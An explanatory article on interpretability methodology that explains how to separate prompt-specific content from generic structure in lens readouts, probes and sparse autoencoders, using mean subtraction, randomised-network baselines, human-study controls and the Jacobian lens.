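# Prompt-specific content and generic model structure in interpretability findings

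## Prompt-specific and generic parts of a finding

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A typical finding about a language model concerns a single prompt, for example that the model's internal state represented the concept "spider" or marked the prompt as a test. Researchers get such findings from tools that convert internal numbers into words, labels or scores, and some of a tool's output may not depend on the prompt. The same words might appear for any prompt. The same score might come from an untrained network, or from a random direction used in place of the one the researcher picked.

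Prompt-specific content is the part of a finding that changes with the prompt because of what the prompt says. Generic structure is the part that stays the same across prompts because it comes from the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the architecture or the method. Telling them apart requires some understanding of what the tools do.

### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one position, and is usually several thousand numbers long. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language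 Models*, published in 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream at the first and last layers. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. At the last, a fixed unembedding matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what the model is likely to write next.

Each row of the unembedding matrix is a direction that corresponds to one token. The model computes the token's score by taking the dot product of that row and the vector.

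Nothing stops a researcher from applying the same matrix several layers early, and this trick is called the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tries it on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Partway up the stack the top words are ones like "been", "not" and "a". After layer 26 "spider" and "legs" show up, and at layer 29 "eight". A ranked list like this is a readout, meaning the output of a tool applied to an activation. Even here the words differ in how much they owe to the prompt: "been" would suit almost any sentence that breaks off at "has", and "spider" would not. (The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, puts one more fixed matrix in front of the unembedding, an average over many prompts of how small changes at that layer alter the final one.)

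Other tools give narrower results than a word list. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether the text is in Spanish. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Researchers label each feature by reading the text that activates it.

Ablation and steering change activations instead of reading them. In ablation, the researcher removes a component or direction by setting it to zero or to its average over some reference prompts, then checks what the model can no longer do. Steering adds a vector to the activation. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, writes this as h ← h + αv, where h is the activation, v the steering direction and α its strength. Researchers commonly compute v as the average activation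 on examples of a behaviour minus the average on counterexamples.

### Splitting a readout in two

Lenses and linear probes have a step in common: they multiply an activation by a matrix that does not depend on the prompt. Call the matrix A and the activation on prompt x, at some chosen layer and position, h(x). Let μ be the average of h over a reference set of prompts. Then

A·h(x) = A·μ + A·(h(x) − μ)

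The term A·μ is the readout of the average activation. It does not depend on x, so it adds the same scores to every readout. The term A·(h(x) − μ) contains whatever the prompt adds. The equation is exact for any μ, which is also its weakness, because it cannot be used to determine which μ is right.

Lenses normalise the vector before unembedding it, as the model does, mainly by dividing it by its size. Within one prompt, this rescales all the scores together without changing the order of the words, but it puts scores from different prompts on slightly different scales. It is therefore cleaner to subtract before normalising.

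A toy example shows the effect the split can have. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words, with directions (1, 0) for "fake", (0.5, 1) for "spider" and (0.5, −1) for "piano". The average activation is μ = (10, 0). A prompt about a spider has activation (10, 3), and a prompt about a piano has activation (10, −3).

| Word | Readout of the average | Spider prompt | Piano prompt | Spider prompt, average subtracted | Piano prompt, average subtracted |
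|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fake | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| spider | 5 | 8 | 2 | +3 | −3 |
| piano | 5 | 2 | 8 | −3 | +3 |

Both prompts rank "fake" first, with a score of 10. A researcher who looked only at the top word for the spider prompt might report that the model had taken the prompt for a fake, and would have reported the same of the piano prompt. Subtracting the average readout (10, 5, 5) reduces "fake" to zero and puts each prompt's own subject first at +3. The subject ranked second in the raw lists, but in a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, many words can have high average scores, and the informative word may then rank too low for anyone to notice.

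Something similar happens in real models. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories in each of three genres: fantasy, science fiction and sports. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over each set and ranked the vocabulary against each average. At layer 29, all three lists began with the same five words in the same order: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful". They then subtracted the model's average activation on a sample of its training text from each genre's average. After that, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", the science fiction list with "humankind" and "humanity", and the sports list with "exhilar" (a fragment of "exhilarating") and "victorious". At layer 40, "enchanted" ranked sixth on the fantasy list even before the subtraction,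 below five words that also ranked high on the other two lists.

These were averages over 200 stories, which is an easier case than a single prompt. Jorgensen and colleagues model an activation as αf + b + v, where f is the concept that the target texts share, α is its strength, b is an offset common to all activations, and v is everything specific to the individual text. Averaging over many stories cancels v, and subtracting the reference average removes b, which leaves αf. With a single prompt, v does not cancel, so subtraction leaves αf + v, and the researcher still has to work out which part is the concept of interest.

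The offset also interferes with steering. Jorgensen and colleagues tried to make GPT-J-6B carry out six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by adding the average activation from worked examples of the task. At layer 15, accuracy was 29.2% with the raw average and 45.7% with the offset subtracted. The gain did not appear at every layer.

### How large the shared part is

In many models, the generic part of an activation is large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computes an average activation for each token type and then the centre of all those averages. The centre's distance from zero grows from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2, and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2. A typical token type's average lies about 0.8 times that distance from the centre in GPT-2's early and middle layers, and only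 0.3 times at the last layer. In Gemma-2 the ratio starts above 1 and settles at 0.6 to 0.7. Averaging by token type hides some variation between prompts, so these ratios probably understate the spread of single activations.

Cosine similarity shows the same thing. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The spider and piano activations in the toy example have a cosine of about 0.83, and after subtraction they point in exactly opposite directions. Before subtraction, cosines in real models are often higher. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports averages above 0.90 between unrelated questions for several Qwen models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), random pairs average between 0.86 and 0.99, depending on the model, at the layers where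 languages share most. That paper also notes that a shared shift does not affect a Pearson correlation computed neuron by neuron, because the calculation subtracts each neuron's average, but can affect a search for nearest neighbours by cosine.

The size of the offset varies between models and between different kinds of vector in the same model. Jorgensen and colleagues found a much smaller offset in the Llama-2 models than in GPT-J. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, a network that carries a running state forward instead of using a transformer's attention, on ten unrelated sentences. The final state vectors had an average cosine of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. Averages of the token outputs for the same sentences had a cosine of only 0.453. The token outputs show that Mamba does not treat the ten sentences alike, which a researcher who compared only the angles between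 state vectors could miss.

### What subtraction can wrongly remove

If a concept is present in every reference prompt, it is part of μ, and subtraction removes it. Suppose the reference set in the toy example held only spider prompts, all with activation (10, 3). Then μ is (10, 3), and the spider prompt's deviation is (0, 0), which contains nothing about spiders. The piano prompt's deviation now has piano at +6 instead of +3, even though neither prompt's activation has changed.

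Subtracting the average can also remove "fake" when it is a correct reading. Gurnee and colleagues report "fake" and "fictional" among the J-lens readouts of Claude models during alignment evaluations, which are staged scenarios that test how a model behaves. If a researcher also took the reference prompts from such evaluations, "fake" might accurately describe all of them, and the subtraction would remove it. Reference prompts from ordinary conversations would leave it in place. A word that scores zero after subtraction may therefore still be present, but no more strongly than in the reference prompts.

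Published methods make this choice in different ways. To get a vector for a concept, Gurnee and colleagues record the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about" that concept, then subtract the average over 100 other concepts. This removes whatever is common to requests to talk about something. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) centres activations on the average of the class averages, so the reference depends on which classes are included. If the classes were joy, anger and fear, for example, centring would remove whatever the three have in common.

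The choice of reference set also affects what remains after subtraction. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, after Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average over web text, "Reply", "News" and "USD" were at the very bottom of both the fantasy and science-fiction lists, probably because stories of any genre differ from web pages. These shared words reflect the comparison with web text rather than a difference between fantasy and science fiction.

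Subtraction can improve an overall score while making the measurement worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a language model's internal representations of demographic groups with survey data. Removing the direction that all groups share raised the overall correlation at layer 17 from 0.185 to 0.301. But the task was to distinguish groups of the same type, such as one combination of age and party from another, and the correlation within each type fell, from 0.455 to 0.375 for age and party and from 0.490 to 0.454 for education and income. The paper attributes the overall gain to a better match of scale between the types and keeps the shared direction in its final analysis.

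### Three things that "generic" can mean

Critics may call a finding generic because the readout is the same across prompts, because the tool is fixed, or because an untrained network has the same structure. Any one of these criticisms can apply without the others.

A readout is constant when its score stays the same as the prompt varies, as with "fake" in the toy example. Detecting this requires readings on other prompts, ideally ones for which the word would be plainly wrong.

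A fixed tool is much more common and need not be a fault, because its output can still change with the activation. The logit lens uses one matrix for all prompts, and so does a linear probe after training. In the toy example, the score for "spider" falls from 8 to 2 because the activation changes, while the three word directions stay the same. The J-lens has one matrix per layer, which Gurnee and colleagues computed from a thousand prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting, the readout at the same token included "orange" if the model had been told to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "nine" and then "seven" if it had been told to work out 3² − 2.

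Averaging loses some information about individual prompts. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) split the Jacobian on a given prompt, the matrix of local effects that goes into the average, into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to that context. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel in the average, leaving directions whose effect on the output is large and consistent across contexts. A tool of this kind may therefore miss a direction that matters only on one particular prompt. Its readings can still vary between prompts. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected in this way may account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation in activations, because how consistently a direction affects the output doesn't determine how far activations move along it between prompts.

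A network with random weights still responds to its input, because different tokens have different embeddings, and these lead to different activations. Structure in an untrained network is therefore a different problem from a constant readout, although it is the one people most easily confuse with it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, with random numbers of matching mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the randomised networks. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and they scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained network. The scores fell to near chance when every occurrence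 of a token received a new random embedding, so the features in the randomised networks were following the input. These features tended to be active on one token or a handful, and unlike those of the trained network, they did not become less tied to single tokens in later layers.

Such a feature changes with the prompt, and subtracting an average would not expose it, since all its activity is deviation from that average. But it gives no evidence that the model learned anything. The same is true of a probe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which predicts the sentiment of film reviews with better-than-trivial accuracy from a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model from Google. The probe's output varies with the words of the reviews, which the random weights pass along in scrambled form. To catch this, a researcher has to repeat the analysis on an untrained network,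 since trying more prompts on the trained one won't reveal it.

Researchers draw different lessons from these results. Results like those of Heap and colleagues support the view that many interpretability findings reflect the method or the statistics of the input text more than anything the model has learned. The J-lens experiments support a more favourable view, that a tool made by averaging over many prompts can still detect what is specific to one prompt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a finding can be judged only by comparison with a stated null model, meaning a version of the model, data or method that lacks the claimed effect.

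## The view that many findings reflect the method or the input statistics

A result is evidence that a network has learned something only if a network that had learned nothing would be less likely to produce it. On the first of the three views, many interpretability findings fail this test. The tools produce maps, features and descriptions that look convincing, but they would produce similar ones from a network with random weights, because the output comes from the method or from patterns in the input.

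A high test score is weaker evidence that a feature reflects something learned if other features often score high too. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a feature reflects something learned. If learned features get a high score 90% of the time and other features 10% of the time, a high score raises the probability to 90%. If other features get a high score 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%. To find out how often other features score high, the researcher has to run the method on a model that has learned nothing.

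### Saliency maps and the first randomisation tests

In interpretability, this argument became prominent through work on image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that matter most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for the predicted class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network and produces cleaner-looking maps.

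In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods in two ways. In the weight-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, from the output down to the input, and redrew the map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change as the weights are replaced.

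For the label-randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. This network can only memorise the labels, because they no longer relate to the images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. In their example, if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

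The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together. The maps from these two failing methods hardly changed in the weight test, no matter how much of the network was random. The guided backpropagation maps changed in the label test, but they still highlighted most of the handwritten digit and would have looked reasonable on inspection.

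Two other methods gave mixed results. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar. With both, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, were scrambled. When the comparison included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the gradient is multiplied by the image, and multiplying an image by noise produces a noisy copy of it.

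Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model or training data, and found it very similar to the maps from guided backpropagation. A one-layer convolutional network shows how this can happen. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a flat region and changes at an edge, so the map traces edges even if the weights are random.

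An edge map is flawed as an explanation of a classifier because it would be the same for any classifier. It still differs for every photograph, so it isn't generic in the sense of giving a constant readout.

### What later work found about the tests

Later experiments partly confirmed these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to weight randomisation. Researchers also apply the test to new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, reports that the maps from its own architecture change greatly when the weights are randomised.

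The failure of guided backpropagation is now less clear. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the original tasks were too easy for the comparison to mean much. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows one digit on a blank background. A good map for the trained network highlights the digit, but a map for a random network might highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. Any similarity between the maps would then be due more to the images than to the method.

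Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right answer differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Maps from a random network covered both photographs. After training, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked only the espresso. They accept the principle that an explanation must depend on the model, but object that both methods pass with suitable tasks, so the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

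Ranking the methods by a score has a similar weakness. Deletion, a common score, replaces the pixels that a map marks as important and measures how fast the classifier's prediction falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed it for more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the pixels. They also proved that, for a linear model, setting pixels to zero makes gradient-times-input and integrated gradients optimal, among others, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient. The choice of measurement therefore decides which explanation looks most faithful, which is the kind of dependence on method that proponents of the first view warn about.

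### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap and colleagues extended weight randomisation to language models in their SAE experiment. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using residual-stream activations from five versions of each.

| Version | Weights | Does a token always get the same embedding? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | Yes |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, except the embedding and unembedding matrices | Yes |
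| Re-randomised, embeddings included | All random | Yes |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights, before any training | Yes |
| Control | As trained, but with random input embeddings | No, a new one at each occurrence |

The re-randomised versions retain some information from training, because matching the mean and variance of the trained weights preserves the overall scale of each matrix. Heap and colleagues suggest this is why these versions resembled the trained model more closely than Step 0 did.

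Heap and colleagues score each explanation by giving it back to Llama 3.1 70B, the language model that wrote it, along with examples in which certain tokens are marked. In some examples the feature is active on the marked tokens, and in others it is not. The model picks out the correctly marked examples, a task known as fuzzing. In a variant called detection, it judges only whether a passage contains any token that activates the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

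Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. They also describe individual features, two picked at random from every fourth layer. Over layers 0 to 16, the ten from the trained model average 0.92, the ten from the re-randomised model with its embeddings kept average 0.83, and the ten from the control average 0.51. Ten features are too few to measure the gap well, but the six from the trained model's later layers average only 0.75, below the re-randomised model's 0.83 in the earlier layers.

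A high score does not guarantee a good description, either. For one feature in layer 12 of the re-randomised model, all five examples on display contain the letters "unted", as in "haunted" and "undaunted". The description is about the token "ol". It scored 0.93. (The description may rest partly on examples not on display.)

The standard measures of reconstruction are cosine similarity and the share of variance explained, which show how closely the SAE's sum of features matches the original activation. On these measures, the randomised models were again closer to the trained model than to the control, on which the SAEs often did far worse. Another measure is how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. This is meaningful only for the trained model, since a random network predicts badly with or without the SAE.

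The pattern persisted when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. They also trained a tiny SAE on Pythia-1B that allowed only four active features at a time. Its reconstruction was clearly worse than that of the full-sized SAEs, but its explanation scores were similar. The explanation score was therefore insensitive to the SAE's quality as well as to the model's training.

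However, random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They also cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its meaningful units, such as rare words, are already sparse, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

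### Why random networks score well

The explanation that Heap and colleagues offer depends on superposition, the idea that a vector can carry more features than it has dimensions so long as only a few are active at once. Write the active features as a long list z, mostly zeros, and let a matrix D compress the list into a shorter vector x, with a little noise:

x = Dz + noise

If an untrained layer then multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

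Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

Wx is the same list z as before, compressed by a different matrix. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore recover z about as well as one trained on x, provided W does not destroy too much information. If z records which word is present, the SAE will find a feature for each common word, even though the layer has learned nothing about words.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps, which may make activations look sparser than the input. Heap and colleagues tested this with artificial data, compressing 512 sparse features into 256 dimensions and passing the result through a small untrained network. They also passed Gaussian noise through the network. Before the network, SAEs needed far fewer active features to represent the structured data than to represent the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the random network produces sparse-looking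 output from almost any input. Word embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through an untrained network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in full-sized models.

High explanation scores require the first of these effects, because a description written from the text can predict a feature only if the feature is connected to the text. The control breaks that connection at the input, so its scores must be near chance.

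### Measures that separate trained from random networks

This account fits the finding that the random networks' features tend to be tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this by taking the passages on which each feature is most active and calculating the entropy of its activity across tokens. The entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and rises as more tokens share it. They treat it as a rough indication of how abstract a feature is. The features below are all from Pythia-6.9B, and the random-weight version keeps the trained embeddings.

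| Version | Layer | Where the feature is active | Entropy | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | "black" | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of personal names, such as "Dunham" and "Jolie" | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Random weights | 16 | "record" | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Random weights | 4 | Words containing "scar", such as "Oscar" and "scarred" | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0 | No clear pattern | 0.56 | 0.50 |

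High entropy alone does not identify an abstract feature. The control's features also have high entropy, because they respond to nothing consistent. High entropy suggests abstraction when the explanation score is also high, as with the feature for personal names. Heap and colleagues found such features only in the trained model. In the random networks, descriptions scored worse for features that covered more tokens. An average score over all features hides this, because a feature for "record" and a feature for names can contribute equally to it.

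Other measures also separate trained networks from random ones. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared the trained Pythia-1B with its random starting weights at layer 10. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on automatic explanation, this time measured by detection, but significantly higher on tasks such as using a few features to identify a person's profession from a short biography or the language of a text. Probes on the residual stream reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one. The 84% shows how far such tasks can be solved from the words alone, so the ten-point difference is a better estimate of what training added than the full 94%.

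In one unexpected result, the random model's SAEs scored higher on a test of whether removing features for one category leaves other categories intact. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the test measures changes in probe accuracy and the random model's probes start out less accurate.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied computation rather than individual features, measuring how the features entering one part of a layer affect those leaving it. In trained networks, each output feature depended on relatively few input features, and this sparsity was always substantially greater than in the corresponding random network. This is what one would expect if training builds specific connections between features that random networks lack.

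### Passing a human test by elimination

Human tests of interpretability can have the same problem as the automatic scores that substitute for human judgement. In a standard test for vision models, participants see images that activate a unit of the network strongly and images that activate it least, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked whether people could pass without the images meant to explain the unit.

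The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what the unit detects. Participants should then have been right half the time. They were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

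Participants could still see the weakly activating images, which allowed them to answer by elimination. A participant who sees that the unit does not respond to corn can reject the new image that shows corn without knowing what the unit does respond to. The control therefore removes the information that the test is meant to measure but leaves other information about the unit.

The shortcut changes the comparison between models. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, so ResNet-50 looked more interpretable. Subtracting each model's own baseline puts ViT-B/32 ahead, by about 27 points to 23. This assumes that people rely on elimination just as much when they have useful images to look at, which they may not. Most of the original performance remains after the subtraction, so the control undermines the ranking much more than the finding that people can understand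 these units.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate, such as clicking where in a new picture a feature is active. They also asked participants who described features in words how confident they were. Of the six models tested, DINOv2, which was trained without labels, had the highest confidence ratings but the worst results on the clicking task, so participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood a feature.

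### How far the argument reaches

The feature for "record" in a random network is active when the text contains the word "record". This does not refute the claim that an activation carries information about that word, which is true of both the random and the trained network. It does mean that a high score does not support the stronger claim that the model has learned a concept of records. As Yona and Greenfeld point out about digits, two networks may give the same answer because it is the right answer for that input.

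Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs capture something in trained models that random models lack. They call the usual metrics useful but insufficient, and recommend that researchers routinely report the same metrics for randomised models. Adebayo and colleagues also qualified their result, noting that an explanation that ignores the weights may still reveal something about the architecture, and that this is enough for some purposes.

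There is therefore good support for the first view's criticism that a high explanation score or a persuasive map should count for little until someone has tried the same method on a suitable comparison. The claim that trained models contain nothing more for these tools to find has much less support, because several measures do differ between trained models and the comparisons.

The suitable comparison depends on where the error could come from. Researchers can randomise the network or the labels, compare the SAE itself with random baselines, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does, or turn any of these into a formal test against a null model. In the vision study, the shortcut was in the images that participants saw, so an untrained network would not have been the natural way to find it.

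## The view that an averaged tool can still read a single prompt

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, argues that averaging over many prompts makes the reading of a single prompt interpretable. Because the lens applies the same matrices to every prompt, it invites nearly the opposite criticism, that its output comes from the lens itself.

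### From one prompt's Jacobian to an average

Take the activation h at some layer and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at position t and at every later position. To a first approximation, the alteration at a later position t′ is

change in h_final(t′) ≈ [∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)] · δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is how much the final vector's i-th number changes per unit change in the activation's j-th number.

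Gurnee and colleagues argue that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things: the model's general disposition to say a word, and the use it is making of that concept in this particular text. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. Strengthening the representation of France might mainly raise the score of "Paris", whereas on a prompt about languages it might raise "French". Across many prompts these uses differ, but a tendency to say "France" itself sooner or later could be common to them. Averaging is meant to keep the common part:

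J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)]

The average runs over positions t, positions t′ at or after t, and the thousand fitting prompts. Each prompt is 128 tokens long and comes from text like the model's training data.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the lens is averaged over two prompts. Raising the first number by one unit raises the score of "France" by 2 on both prompts. Raising the second by one unit raises the score by 3 on one prompt and lowers it by 3 on the other. The average effects are 2 and 0, so the averaged lens reads only the first number.

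To read an activation, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with J:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Multiplying h by J roughly approximates the final-layer vector, which the model's normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U then turn into scores. The softmax converts these scores into probabilities without changing their order. Ignoring normalisation, a word whose row in W_U is u has the score u · (J · h) = (Jᵀu) · h, where Jᵀu is the word's J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, once the linear part of the normalisation is folded into u, this vector is also the direction in which a small change to h raises the word's score fastest on average across contexts.

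Some details differ from the formula. The lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. The published code also sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and *REVEAL* (2026) warns that replacing the sum with a mean generally changes how much each source position counts. It also points out that the normalisation step has its own context-dependent derivative. Averaging effects on the final vector is therefore not quite the same as averaging effects on word scores.

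### Why a fixed matrix can give different readings

Like any fixed matrix, the J-lens gives different readings for different activations. In the toy example, the J-lens vector for "France" is (2, 0), so "France" scores 8 on an activation of (4, 1) and 2 on an activation of (1, 5).

J alone therefore describes only the model. It is a list of directions labelled with words, fixed before anyone types a prompt. To claim that "France" is active on a particular prompt, a researcher must show that the activation lies further along the "France" direction than activations usually do. This comparison is needed because J is derived from small changes, but the lens multiplies J by the entire activation, so every readout includes the fixed term J·μ.

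Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, draw the same line for a model's weights. They treat the output of a weight matrix as a sum of columns, each multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. If w is a column and f(x) is its multiplier on prompt x, then

- the effect of one extra unit of w on the word scores is r(x) = W_U · J(x) · w
- the contribution that w actually makes on prompt x is f(x) · r(x)
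- the averaged readout is W_U · J · w, with J averaged over prompts.

They call the averaged readout a "parameter footprint" and distinguish it from the contribution on any individual prompt. For one column in Mistral-7B, an open language model, the highest-scoring words are "terrain", "slope" and "landscape", and "Grade" is at the other end of the list. This does not mean a given prompt is about landscapes, because the column contributes nothing if f(x) is zero and pushes towards "Grade" if f(x) is negative. In tests on nine models, the readouts predicted with 98.0% accuracy whether a word's score would rise or fall. This is good evidence about what the weights would do if active, but it does not show whether a prompt activates them.

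Averaging can also hide a direction that matters on individual prompts, as with the second number in the toy example. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes the related point that content with no influence on the output adds nothing to the Jacobian, so the lens scores it near zero even if it is present. Because J is an average over the fitting prompts, the score depends on the content's influence across those prompts, which may differ from its influence on the prompt being read.

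### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The J-lens is one of several tools that differ only in what they do to the activation before normalisation and unembedding.

| Lens | What it passes on | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h, as if J were the identity matrix | Nothing to fit |
| Tuned lens | B·h + b | Training B and b to match the model's final prediction |
| J-lens | J·h | Averaging Jacobians over prompts |

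The logit lens works well in late layers, where activations already resemble those of the final layer, and poorly in earlier ones. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the eventual answer instead of the steps towards it. On a prompt for which the model had to work out "Mars" and then its colour, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers as percentages of the model's depth.)

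They compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. They regard this as a merit, because a lens can predict the output well without revealing how the model reached it.

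The comparison also exposed generic structure in the tuned lens. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens did. This advantage almost disappeared when the researchers removed the constant b, which is the same for every prompt. The better predictions in those layers therefore don't show that the tuned lens was reading more from the activation.

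### Tests of whether the readout follows the prompt

Gurnee and colleagues ran many trials of their sentence-copying test, in which a model thinks about something unrelated as it copies. The target was either a member of some category or the value of an arithmetic expression. A trial counted as a hit if the target word ranked first at any layer and position. The hit rate was about zero when the model was not told to think about the target. When it was told to, the target appeared on a substantial fraction of trials, and more often in larger models. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant lowered the rate, but not to zero.

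A word that the lens produced for every prompt would not have a near-zero baseline. This baseline is more convincing because the scoring rule gave each target many chances to appear. However, mentioning the target in the prompt without asking the model to do anything with it produced almost as many hits. Much of the effect is therefore priming by a word in the prompt rather than a response to the instruction. That priming is specific to the prompt, but anyone who reads the prompt can also see the word.

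A second experiment kept the text and the lens the same and changed the question before the text. One passage broke off where an adjective should follow. When asked for the next word, the model output "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top ten words anywhere in the passage. When the question was about the next word's part of speech, adjective-related words appeared at three positions, a difference that must come from the question. The result would be stronger if wrong labels such as "noun" did not also rise, because a question about parts of speech might prime all of them.

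A stronger version of this test used eleven passages with regular line breaks. To continue such a passage, the model has to track the line length. It did this correctly, but almost no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked for the line length of one passage, it answered 46, and two-digit numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at still more positions, although the model never wrote one. The researchers then edited the activations, replacing lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The answers changed to 65 and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The model was evidently using the line length in all three tasks, so a word's absence from the readout does not show that the model lacks the information.

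A word's presence in the readout also does not show how the model classifies the text. In another experiment, the prompt included an instruction to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose in the readout, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-lens component removed, hardly moved. Across four experiments of this kind, genuine examples of the imagined property moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. The word in the readout came from the instruction, and a researcher who ignored the instruction might conclude that the model had misidentified the language.

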